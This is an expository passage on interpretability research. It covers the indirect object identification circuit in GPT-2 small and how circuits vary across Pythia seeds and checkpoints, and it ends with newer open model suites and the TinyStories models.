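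The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". This is typical of induction heads, which were known from earlier work. If a text contains "A B" and "A" comes up again, an induction head attends to "B" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, here 2.2 or 4.11, which records at each word the word before it. The record at "went" matches the second "John", so the induction head attends there. In this circuit, the match instead indicates that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared.

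Patching supported this too. The researchers replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences where the first "John" was in a different position. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When they changed the name but kept its position, the effect was less than 8% as large.

The evidence is weaker for these early heads than for the name movers. The researchers wrote that they had skipped some checks for lack of time. They also left the MLP blocks largely unexplored. Removing any single block after the first did little harm, but the model couldn't do the task with all of them removed.

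The complete circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, though the conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28 and *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) gives 24. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of everything outside it with the average activity from the sentences with unrelated names. The circuit alone reached 87% of the full model's logit difference.

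That figure is limited evidence for the circuit, because a smaller circuit, without the heads that oppose the answer or act as backups, came even closer to the full model. A stricter test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks whether both get worse by the same amount. They did for most choices of heads, but when the researchers searched for the worst choice, they found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. The full model could evidently do the task in ways that the circuit left out, and the researchers reported this as a failure on their hardest test.

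### Heads that oppose the answer, and heads that replace others

Path patching also revealed two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that attend to the correct name, "Mary", as the name movers do, but lower its score. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and guessed that they help the model hedge, since a confident mistake produces a high loss in training.

The backup heads were more surprising. When the researchers knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the altered model and selected eight heads that now contributed to the answer, using a cutoff they described as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two others attend equally to both names, one attends mostly to the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. The researchers suspected that the backups came from dropout,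 which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might favor networks with backups.

McDougall and colleagues later found that 10.7 has a more general role, copy suppression. When earlier layers already predict a word that appears in the text, 10.7 lowers that word's score. In the example sentence, the name movers in layer 9 raise the score of "Mary" and 10.7 lowers it.

This changes how one should read the 5% figure. If the name movers stop promoting "Mary", 10.7 has less to suppress, so it suppresses less. Wang and colleagues had already found that after the knockout, the negative heads did less harm and 10.7 even helped slightly. So part of what looked like spare heads taking over was weaker suppression.

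*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) takes up the same question, but swaps the output of 9.6 and 9.9 in graded doses instead of removing the heads outright. The doses range from a quarter of a full swap to four times a full swap, with 300 pairs of prompts at each dose. The study leaves out two of the heads on the backup list, 9.0 and 9.7, because they are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9. Heads in one layer work in parallel, so changing 9.6 or 9.9 can't affect what 9.0 and 9.7 compute. The original knockout also included 10.0, but that head is in a later layer, so it can't affect them either. Therefore 9.0 and 9.7 can't have responded to the knockout, whatever they contribute to the answer.

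Finding the circuit by hand took a long series of experiments, each depending on the last. In 2023 Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the IOI study, and colleagues published ACDC, an algorithm that finds circuits by pruning a network's connections step by step. *IBCircuit*, which presents a newer method, starts its evaluation by checking whether the method can reproduce the circuits that people had already found.

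GPT-2 small was still in regular use in 2026. *What Survives Distillation?* compares it with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate it. The name movers and S-inhibition heads are all in layers 7 to 10, which the smaller model doesn't have, so the study looks for other heads that have taken over the name movers' role. By then the circuit was so familiar that GPT-5 could describe it and list heads by number, in an answer printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026).

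### Three heads in one model, two in its relatives

All these results come from a single set of weights. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-2 small with five closely related models by how many attention heads carry the answer in each.

Their test uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the repeated name. If the base sentence is the one about Mary and John above, the donor sentence ends "Mary gave a drink to", and its right answer is "John". The researchers run the base sentence but replace the outputs of a set of heads S, at the last word only, with those from the donor sentence. The swap succeeds if the model gives "John" a higher score than "Mary", and μ(S) is the share of pairs on which it succeeds. A set is sufficient if μ(S) is above 0.9, and the circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest sufficient set.

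This test is much less demanding than the one for the 26-head circuit, which had to do the task with everything else knocked out. Here the rest of the network keeps running, and the chosen heads only have to change its answer.

The models are small enough that He and colleagues could test every combination of the 14 heads with the largest individual effects in each model. They ran all 16,384 combinations on 2,048 sentence pairs, about 34 million swaps per model. They also tested each of the 144 heads alone and in every pair, so they would have found any sufficient set of one or two heads.

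Mistral, a Stanford project unrelated to the French company of the same name, trained five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, each from a different random seed.

| Model | Accuracy | Best single head, μ | Best two heads, μ | Best three heads, μ | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 8.4, 10.10 |
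| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 8.7, 9.0 |

The three heads in the GPT-2 small row are all S-inhibition heads, so He and colleagues, using their own sentences and code, confirmed the original study's finding that reversing the output of these heads reverses the answer. But the 14 heads they found most influential included three that the published circuit lacks and left out 9.6, one of the original name movers.

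GPT-2 small needs three heads and each of the others needs two. The exact counts depend on the cutoff. GPT-2 small's three heads would have missed it with eleven fewer successes out of 2,048, and seeds 49 and 343 also pass only narrowly. Such close cases are easy to get wrong on a small sample. When a claim about circuit size was false by half a percentage point, an ordinary estimate supported it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

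The contrast between the models doesn't depend on the cutoff. The best two heads in GPT-2 small change the answer on 47% of sentence pairs, while the best two in every other model do so on at least 90%. With a cutoff of 0.95, GPT-2 small needs four heads and the others need two or three.

The difference may come from the training recipe rather than the random seed. The Stanford project trained its five models on OpenWebText, a public dataset, and they scale their attention scores differently in each layer. The five differ from one another only in seed, and they all need two heads, one in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. GPT-2 small needs three, all in layers 7 and 8.

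He and colleagues also studied ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a model of similar size, that differed only in seed. On IOI all ten were between 91% and 99% accurate. The answer depended on one head in two runs, two heads in four runs, and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads, though they had ruled out only single heads and pairs, not every set of three or four. The best single head changed the answer on 99.4% of sentence pairs in one run and on 23.6% in another. So a change of seed can alter how many heads a task needs, even when accuracy hardly changes.

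The run that needed five heads is the original, released simply as Pythia-160m. From step 20,000 to the end of training, its accuracy on IOI stayed between 94% and 100%, while the smallest sufficient set of heads grew from one to five, changing size twelve times across the checkpoints that He and colleagues examined.

GPT-2 small is a poor guide to the details of other models, such as how many heads a task uses or how the work is divided among them. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and found a similarly small set of heads writing directly to the output, but some of those heads didn't attend to the two names. Xu reports that in three larger models from other developers, different types of head matter most for IOI.

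Wang and colleagues compared their study to biologists' work on model organisms. The comparison holds up better for the phenomena they found than for their particular numbers, which describe GPT-2 small. Researchers now know to look in other models for attention heads that oppose the right answer, compensate for one another, or pass on a position instead of a name.

### Why the accuracy figures disagree

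Published figures for how often GPT-2 small gets IOI right range from 13% to 99.6%, even though everyone can use the same weights.

| Source | Prompts | What counts as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 100,000, from 15 templates | "Mary" scores above "John" | 99.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | the same kind, with an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" | "Mary" scores above "John" | 76.6% |
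| He and colleagues | 4,096, from 12 templates | "Mary" scores above "John" | 99.6% |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 300, from 4 templates | the first word the model writes is "Mary" | 79.7% |
| Xu | not specified for GPT-2 | "Mary" is the most probable next token | 13% |
| Xu | not specified for GPT-2 | "Mary" scores above "John" | 57% |

Much of the difference comes from the scoring. Comparing only the two names ignores all other words, so a model that gives "the" the highest probability still passes if it ranks "Mary" above "John". It would fail under the stricter rule, which is based on what the model actually writes. Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of 49%, so other words often had a good chance of ranking first.

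Results also depend on the prompts, even when the scoring is the same. The circuit relies on detecting which name occurs twice, so Wang and colleagues tried to make it fail by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompt, which made both names occur twice. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23.4% of these prompts, up from 0.7% without the added sentence. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

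Both effects probably contribute to the 79.7% accuracy that Moghadasi and Ghaderi report. They let the model write three tokens and checked whether the first word was the right name. Most of the errors came from one of the eight objects in their sentences, "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" but on only 19 of the other 255, where its accuracy was 92.5%.

A likely explanation is that the model continues "John gave the keys to" with "the", as in "the keys to the house". This scoring counts that as a failure even if the model ranks "Mary" well above "John". Wang and colleagues' templates introduce each object with "a", so "keys" would not have fitted them. Comparing the scores of the two names on those 45 prompts would be enough to test this explanation. Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their 79.7% as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the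 99.3% figure is for a different measure.

The phage treaty specified growth conditions as well as phages, but researchers who use GPT-2 small have never agreed on a set of indirect object identification (IOI) prompts or how to score them.

Xu's figures are harder to explain. The 13% comes from strict scoring, but the 57% comes from comparing the two names, as Wang and colleagues did, and is barely better than chance. Xu describes a set of 500 prompts built from a single ordinary template, on which the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model ranked the right name higher 99.8% of the time. Xu chose words that are single tokens for the three larger models in the study. The paper doesn't specify which GPT-2 weights, tokenizer or prompts produced the GPT-2 figures, so readers can't trace the gap from the paper alone.

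Xu concludes that GPT-2 small does not solve IOI and that only larger models solve it reliably. The other evidence is strongly against this. GPT-2 small scored 99.6% on templates that He et al. wrote, after they had checked that their code reproduced the standard implementation's outputs almost exactly. Xu's result is more likely due to an error or an unreported difference in the GPT-2 test.

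## The Pythia suite

OpenAI released one finished version of GPT-2 small and kept the training text private. Researchers can study what its attention heads do, but they can't watch the heads develop or check which text the model had been trained on at each stage. EleutherAI built the Pythia suite to help study such questions. In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues list what a set of models for research should have: public weights and data, a known training order, many checkpoints, and a consistent design across sizes. They found no existing set that met all these conditions. GPT-Neo came with at least 30 checkpoints per model, BLOOM with 8 and OPT with 2.

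Pythia originally had eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a collection of mostly English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents. The suite later gained two smaller sizes, with 14 and 31 million parameters. The table lists the original eight sizes and the number of training runs on the ordinary Pile now available for each.

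| Parameters | Layers | Attention heads in total | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁴) | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 | 48 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 160 million | 12 | 144 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 410 million | 24 | 384 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 1.0 billion | 16 | 128 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 1.4 billion | 24 | 384 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 2.8 billion | 32 | 1,024 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 6.9 billion | 32 | 1,024 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 12 billion | 36 | 1,440 | 1.2 | 1 |

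### What the design holds fixed

All the models train on the same text in the same order. Each training step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and each model trains for 143,000 steps, or 299.9 billion tokens. At step 20,000, for example, the smallest and largest models have both trained on the same 42 billion tokens, so if only the larger one can do a task, the difference is not due to the text.

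Each run has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one after every 1,000 steps. Experimenters can use them to vary the amount of training while keeping the model and the data fixed.

EleutherAI also released a tool that reconstructs the exact text used at any training step. Biderman and colleagues used it to test whether models memorise text better if they read it late in training. They gave the 12-billion-parameter model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 correctly. Memorised sequences were spread through training at a nearly constant rate rather than becoming more common towards the end, so the order of the text had little effect on memorisation.

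A researcher can also go back to a checkpoint and rerun the rest of training with one change. Biderman and colleagues did this with four model sizes, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 21 billion tokens of training text. On WinoBias, a test of stereotypes about gender and occupation, the retrained models gave fewer stereotyped answers than the originals. The 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotyped answer to favouring the opposite one. Comparing models trained on two different datasets could not have shown that the pronouns caused such a change, because the datasets would have differed in many other ways.

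The two versions of the Pile make a less clean comparison. The deduplicated one has only 207 billion tokens, so models trained on it read everything about one and a half times. They had fewer repeated documents within the dataset but saw part of the dataset twice. (On standard benchmarks, removing duplicates had no clear benefit.)

For the sake of consistency, EleutherAI accepted choices that it expected to hurt the smaller models. One concerns the order of work within a layer. In GPT-2, the MLP block reads the lists of numbers after the attention heads have added to them. In Pythia, both read the same input:

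h_next = h + Attn(h) + MLP(h)

Pythia models run the attention and MLP blocks of each layer in parallel, so a head can't affect the MLP block in its own layer, whereas a GPT-2 head can. This difference matters when comparing circuits in the two, even at similar sizes. The parallel design was expected to reduce performance, but the models did about as well as OPT models of the same size.

The Pythia models vary in more than parameter count. As the table shows, the learning rate falls as the models grow, and the 1-billion-parameter model has only a third as many attention heads as the 410-million one. Any of these factors could explain a difference in behavior between two sizes.

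### Ten runs from one recipe

With one run per size, a researcher can't tell whether a finding results from the training recipe or from chance in that run. *PolyPythias* addresses this for the five smallest sizes with 45 runs and about 7,000 checkpoints. Each run has new initial weights and a new ordering of the training text, so either could cause a difference between two runs.

At each size, models trained with different seeds reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests and improved at similar times, but they didn't give the same answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 when two models always choose the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, agreement with the original run peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The researchers suspect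 that the models all began with the same wrong default answers, so the early peak probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge.

They also trained simple classifiers to read seven kinds of information from the models' activations, such as parts of speech and the topic of a text. This information became readable on a similar schedule at every model size, mostly between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The average correlation between the learning curves of different sizes was 0.94 or higher on all three measures.

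Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, had sudden jumps in training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. To investigate, the researchers computed summary statistics of the weights at each checkpoint and fitted a model that sorted the checkpoints into five states. The normal runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers skipped one and later fell back to an earlier one. They departed from the usual sequence long before their accuracy dropped. The method is not yet a practical early warning, because predicting a run's final performance required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The failures also show that relying on a single run is risky, because a group with only seed 3 would have been studying a failed run without knowing it.

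Models with similar accuracy can divide the work differently internally. Across the ten runs of Pythia-160m, He and colleagues found that the answer to the IOI task depended on anywhere from one to five heads.

### Different heads, same steps

Before most of these extra runs existed, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues asked whether a circuit stays the same as training continues and as models get bigger. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), they followed four tasks through Pythia's checkpoints: IOI, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, choosing a later year to complete a range of dates, and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject ("The keys on the cabinet are").

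Tigges and colleagues used an automatic method because path patching every connection by hand would have taken too long. The method uses gradients to estimate how much the result would change if each connection carried information from an altered sentence. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. They found circuits in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured only task performance in larger models, up to 12 billion.

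The models learned each task after training on similar amounts of text. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the task, larger models learned no faster. On IOI, the two largest models learned more slowly than the mid-sized ones. The attention heads used for the tasks also emerged at similar points in training. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and name movers emerged between 2 and 8 billion, during or just before the improvement on IOI.

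Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, the main head for continuing sequences such as the days of the week, lost that role towards the end of training as head 11.0 took it over. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed, presumably because other heads compensated.

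To find out whether the method of solving IOI had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues split it into three steps. Induction and duplicate token heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads pass that information on, and a last group of heads promotes the right name or suppresses the wrong one. For each step they calculated

importance = (effect of removing the heads in question) / (effect of removing all components that could play that part)

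where the effect is the change in the gap between the two names' scores. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed fairly steady through training in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with no sharp changes when heads swapped roles.

Pythia-160m, however, does the task without the duplicate token heads that the larger models use. Copy suppression heads lower the right name's score in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they help the model choose it. Both names already have high scores when these heads act, and the heads lower the score of the name that occurs more often, which is the wrong one.

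Circuits also tended to have more components in larger models, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. This may be partly because larger models generally have more attention heads.

This is good evidence that a broad description of a circuit can stay accurate even when the heads in it change. It is weaker evidence about finer details, and it comes from easy tasks, one family of models, and only 70 example sentences for IOI. Tigges and colleagues expected that harder tasks, which allow more ways to reach the answer, might give different results.

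Later work raised a problem with the dates. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied the readout, the matrix that converts a model's final activations into a score for every possible next token. This matrix is also learned during training. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B wrongly continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". When the researchers applied the readout from the end of training to the same activations, "are" scored higher. The model had already represented that the subject was plural, but its readout could not yet use that information.

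In Pythia, the readout reorganises mainly between steps 512 and 1,600. Researchers date many of the first abilities to around the same time, so some of those dates may reflect when the readout changed rather than when the ability formed. Some of Tigges and colleagues' head scores have this problem because they were computed through the readout. To test the explanation, He, Shen and colleagues trained small models on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, in Pythia's order, and changed only how fast the readout learned. When it learned faster, the models' answers caught up with their activations sooner. They ran each setting only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

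### What licenses a claim about another model

Trott asks which other models probably have a circuit that researchers find in GPT-2, and what would justify thinking so. Scientists usually generalize to a population from a representative sample, but nobody has defined the population of language models or shown how to sample it. Researchers would also first have to decide what it means for two models to have the "same" circuit, since the numbering of heads is arbitrary.

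Trott borrows an approach from neurophysiology, where researchers identify types of neuron by their genes, functions, timing and connections, even though no two brains have identical wiring. Trott's equivalents for language models are five "axes of correspondence", or ways in which components of two models might match.

| Axis | What the two components share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | what they do | both copy a name to the output |
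| Positional | where they are, in absolute terms or relative to the network's depth | both are halfway through the layers |
| Developmental | when they appear in training | both appear after 2 billion tokens |
| Relational | how they connect to other components | both depend on a head that records the previous token |
| Configurational | their geometry in the space of weights or activations | both occupy a corresponding region of that space |

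A claim can hold on one axis and fail on another. Name movers in Pythia matched across sizes in function and timing, but the heads that filled the role changed. Induction heads match on four of the axes. They do the same thing in many models, appear at similar times, work with a previous-token head, and tend to be at similar relative depths. Trott suggests they generalise so well because their job is simple and directly useful for predicting the next token.

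Trott first tested something even simpler, attention to the immediately preceding token (1-back attention). Trott tracked the highest previous-token score in each of 36 models, with nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters.

The timing, around step 1,000, was so consistent that a single curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95% of the variation. The average correlation between two models' curves was 0.99 for models of the same size with different seeds and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Any two curves that stay flat, rise once and level off will correlate well, so the shared onset is more informative than these correlations. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher peaks. Trott computed these scores directly from the attention patterns, without the readout, so the timing problem that He, Shen and colleagues found does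 not affect the measurements.

The heads' positions varied more. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest 1-back heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, the heads tended somewhat towards the middle layers, but without much agreement.

The experiment supports this contrast between timing and position for the start of training. It provides little evidence about later training, because 12 of the 16 checkpoints were from the first 1,000 steps. Tracking only the highest score would also miss a change in which head had that score, like the changes Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia-160m.

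Trott measured only attention patterns, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), another study of Pythia, suggests that previous-token heads help models copy repeated sequences. It looked for heads that help with this copying whether the words are common or rare. The odds of being such a head were 3.7 to 14.4 times as high for previous-token heads as for other heads.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), by Pamela Rivière and Trott, examined heads with a more complicated function, helping a model choose between the meanings of an ambiguous word. The layers of the most important heads also varied from seed to seed, as Biderman and colleagues note in their 2026 position paper.

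Configurational matches are harder to define. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues from experiments up to Pythia-70m that two seeds learn the same features, but only up to a rotation. A feature here is a direction in the space of activations. Both models may have the same arrangement of directions, with one arrangement rotated as a whole relative to the other. If so, comparing coordinates directly can miss a real similarity until a researcher finds the rotation that aligns them. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) tested whether two seeds match better in their original axes than after a random rotation, and found that they partly do.

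Trott also replies to several objections. One is that interpretability could be idiographic, describing individual cases without needing general laws. Trott accepts that generalisation would then not matter, but points out that the field's founders hoped for universal circuits. In an influential 2020 essay, Chris Olah and colleagues warned that without such circuits, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

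Another objection is that automatic tools will soon find the circuits in any new model, leaving no need to extrapolate. Trott answers that researchers would still need a way to describe how those circuits resemble one another. The work of Tigges and colleagues supports this, because their tool found circuits at many checkpoints, but they needed separate tests of what the heads did to show that the method of solving IOI had stayed the same.

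Trott accepts that a shared function is probably the only strict requirement for calling two circuits the same. The other axes add evidence, and differences along them are informative. For instance, if two circuits do the same job but appear at different times, another difference between the models may explain the delay.

One objection is that 1-back heads are too simple and the models too similar. Trott replies that this was deliberate, because if findings didn't generalise between seeds of one recipe, there would be little hope for harder cases. That is a fair defence of the experiment as a first step, but success in the easiest case can't show how far the approach extends. The last objection is that most developers don't release seeds or checkpoints. Trott agrees that this makes generalisation hard to study but doesn't think it makes the question less important, and recommends Pythia and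 OLMo 2 in the meantime.

### What Pythia lacks, and what has joined it

Pythia contains only base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions or reason through problems. Researchers therefore can't use it to study the effects of that training. All its models learned from a single, mostly English dataset, so researchers also can't use it to tell which findings depend on the data.

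Pythia's methods date from 2023 or earlier. The models can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the largest scores about as well as random guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026). *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which compares the order in which models acquire skills, left out every Pythia model below 410 million parameters because of poor performance. The largest Pythia model trained with different seeds has 410 million parameters, so it is the only size with ten seeds that performs well enough for such a study.

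The best-known later models with open training data come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Its OLMo 2 models have 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2's *OLMo 2* page lists up to 5 trillion training tokens for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, about 17 times as many as Pythia's, and up to 6 trillion for the largest. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes later models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 released data, code and intermediate checkpoints for both generations.

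The Pythia suite has no post-trained models, but some other fully open families do. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus because their developers saved a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Olmo 3 also has three lines of post-training that start from the same base model: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that goes straight to reinforcement learning. This lets an experimenter hold the base model fixed and vary the post-training.

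The release is also complete enough for another organisation to repeat the training. Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, retrained the 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on Google's chips and software, and matched the original on held-out tests. The Pythia seeds show that two models can match on such tests and still distribute their computation differently across internal components.

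Ai2 released Olmicro, a closer counterpart to Pythia, on November 30, 2026. It has five model sizes, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and 1,707 checkpoints. Ai2 presents it as Pythia's approach applied to newer models, and the models can process about 64,000 tokens at once. Unlike in Pythia, the amount of text in the main stage of training rises with model size, from 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens, so the finished models differ in both size and amount of training text.

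Olmicro also differs in architecture, with full attention in only a fifth of its layers. The rest use a recurrent method that updates a running summary of the text. Researchers will have far fewer layers to search for name movers or 1-back heads, and may find that the recurrent layers perform some of the same functions.

Other open releases in 2026 differed more from Pythia's design. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters on each token, with checkpoints from every major stage of training. *SwaFlow* (2026) provides 386 saved training states and the order of the data for a flow-based language model.

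Pythia remained in use alongside these newer models. *LensLapse* (2026), a tool for watching a model's predictions develop over training, runs the smallest Pythias in a web browser, so students can use it without special hardware. Pythia also remained useful for comparing seeds, because Olmicro has only one model at each size. The studies that compared seeds in November 2026, including He and colleagues' count of IOI heads, still relied on Pythia.

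## The TinyStories models

The TinyStories models were trained only on short stories for small children, while Pythia, the other set of models built for research, was trained on a broad mixture of text.

Ronen Eldan, a mathematician, joined Microsoft Research in 2022 and wanted a cheap way to study language models. According to Quanta Magazine's *Tiny Language Models Come of Age* (2023), he first planned to train small models on one kind of maths problem, and thought of stories after reading one to his five-year-old daughter. *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) reports that models the size of GPT-2 small could rarely write coherent text beyond a few words. Coherent English may require a larger network, or small networks may have been overwhelmed by everything else in their training text, such as the facts in Wikipedia. Eldan and Yuanzhi Li tested the second idea by removing most of that material.

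### Two million stories from 1,500 words

Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write the stories, but the results were repetitive. When Eldan asked GPT-4 for stories for four-year-olds, about a fifth were about children in a park who were scared of the slides. He and Li therefore made a list of about 1,500 words that a child of three or four might know. For each story, a program randomly picked a verb, a noun and an adjective from the list, along with features such as a dialogue or a plot twist. One prompt specified the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", a dialogue and a bad ending. GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl who decorates her room in an ancient house until a thunderstorm brings down the roof.

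The finished dataset has about 2 million stories. The released models have roughly 1 to 33 million parameters, and each trains on a single graphics processor in at most 30 hours. These sizes leave out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) includes the embeddings and counts 68 million parameters in the 33-million model, more than half the size of GPT-2 small.

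To grade the models, Eldan and Li wrote about 50 story openings and had each model complete each opening ten times. GPT-4 then scored the completions out of ten. In the table, width is how many numbers the network keeps for each token.

| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency with the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 64, 12 layers | 6.19 | 4.84 | 4.75 |
| Width 128, 12 layers | 7.25 | 6.02 | 7.20 |
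| Width 768, 1 layer | 7.35 | 6.00 | 7.25 |
| Width 768, 8 layers | 8.62 | 7.02 | 9.34 |
| GPT-2 small | 5.40 | 3.70 | 4.32 |
| GPT-2 large | 6.43 | 4.30 | 6.04 |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 8.21 | 9.93 |

A model's width mattered more for factual knowledge, and its depth mattered more for keeping track of characters. A one-layer model could complete some factual sentences but failed every test that required tracking who had done what. During training, grammar stopped improving before consistency and creativity did.

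The comparison with GPT-2 is less informative, because GPT-2 was not trained specifically on children's stories. GPT-4 had also written some of the training stories that in effect served as the standard for its grading. Chandra Bhagavatula of the Allen Institute for AI told Quanta Magazine that he would have liked to see human grades too, though he doubted that any bias would affect comparisons between story models.

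Eldan and Li also checked whether the models were repeating their training data. They cut off 100 training stories after about 40% of the text and had the models finish them. Most completions differed greatly from the original endings, and most of their four- and five-word sequences appeared nowhere in the training data. Eldan and Li couldn't rule out that a model was reusing whole plots with new details.

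### A world small enough to explain

A researcher can at least imagine listing everything a TinyStories model has learned, because it was trained on simple stories about things like parks, pets, lost toys and saying sorry. A complete account of GPT-2 small would have to cover whatever it learned from millions of web pages. Ellie Pavlick, who studies language models at Brown University, compared working on small models to sequencing the fruit fly's genome instead of the human one.

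Delbrück had a similar reason for working on phages. He wanted to understand reproduction, and a phage was about the simplest thing that reproduces. Phages are naturally simple because the bacterium carries out most of their reproduction, whereas a TinyStories model is an ordinary transformer for which Eldan and Li simplified the material to be learned. Phages do reproduce, which is what Delbrück wanted to explain, but it is less clear that story models do whatever makes larger models hard to understand. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which also uses the dataset, predicts that story models will develop simple circuits, such as one for indirect object identification, but not highly intricate ones.

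Eldan and Li briefly examined their own models' attention heads and neurons, with encouraging results. In a one-layer model with 16 attention heads, some heads attended a fixed distance back, and others followed the content of the story. As the model wrote about Tom and Lucy looking for a banana, one head linked "the" and "a" to "banana", and another linked most words to the two names. In the 1-million-parameter model, one neuron was active on pronouns used as subjects, another on actions, and a third where a story first introduced its main character. Two neurons from the largest GPT-2 had no apparent role. Eldan and Li called this evidence preliminary, and it rests on a few neurons that they judged by eye from 20 stories.

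### Word counts, early weights and known neurons

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind asked how much of a story model's behaviour simple word statistics could describe. In Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, each rule keeps, drops or replaces with a wildcard each of the last few tokens, then looks up what followed that pattern in the training data:

R(t) = (times the pattern is followed by t) / (times the pattern is followed by anything)

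For example, one rule counts what followed the exact words "the tired dog", and another counts what followed "the", any word, and "dog". For 79% of the predictions of a 160-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, the best rule had the same top choice as the model. Rules that use little context fitted well early in training, and rules that use more context gradually replaced them.

The 79% figure is generous, because Nguyen chose the best of many rules for each prediction after seeing what the model predicted. It means that a short statistical description of a prediction usually exists, but nobody can yet say in advance which rule will apply. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions, not explanations.

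Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, started from the mathematics of training. They showed that early in training, a transformer without MLP blocks has weights close to values that one can calculate from the text. After s steps at learning rate η, the matrix that turns the network's activity into predictions is approximately sηB, where

B(i,j) = P(i) × [P(j|i) − 1/V]

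Here P(i) is how common word i is, P(j|i) is how often word j follows it, and V is the number of words in the vocabulary. The link from "red" to "ball" is therefore strong if "red" is common and "ball" follows it more often than the average word does. The formulas for the other weights also use the wider context, which links "fish" to "pond".

To test the formulas, they trained a three-layer model on TinyStories, keeping only the 3,000 most common words. They compared the real and calculated weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. At a low learning rate, the similarity never fell below 0.998. At ten times that rate, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes through the data. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, equivalent to guessing among all 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing among about 210, and the model was still far from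 able to write a story.

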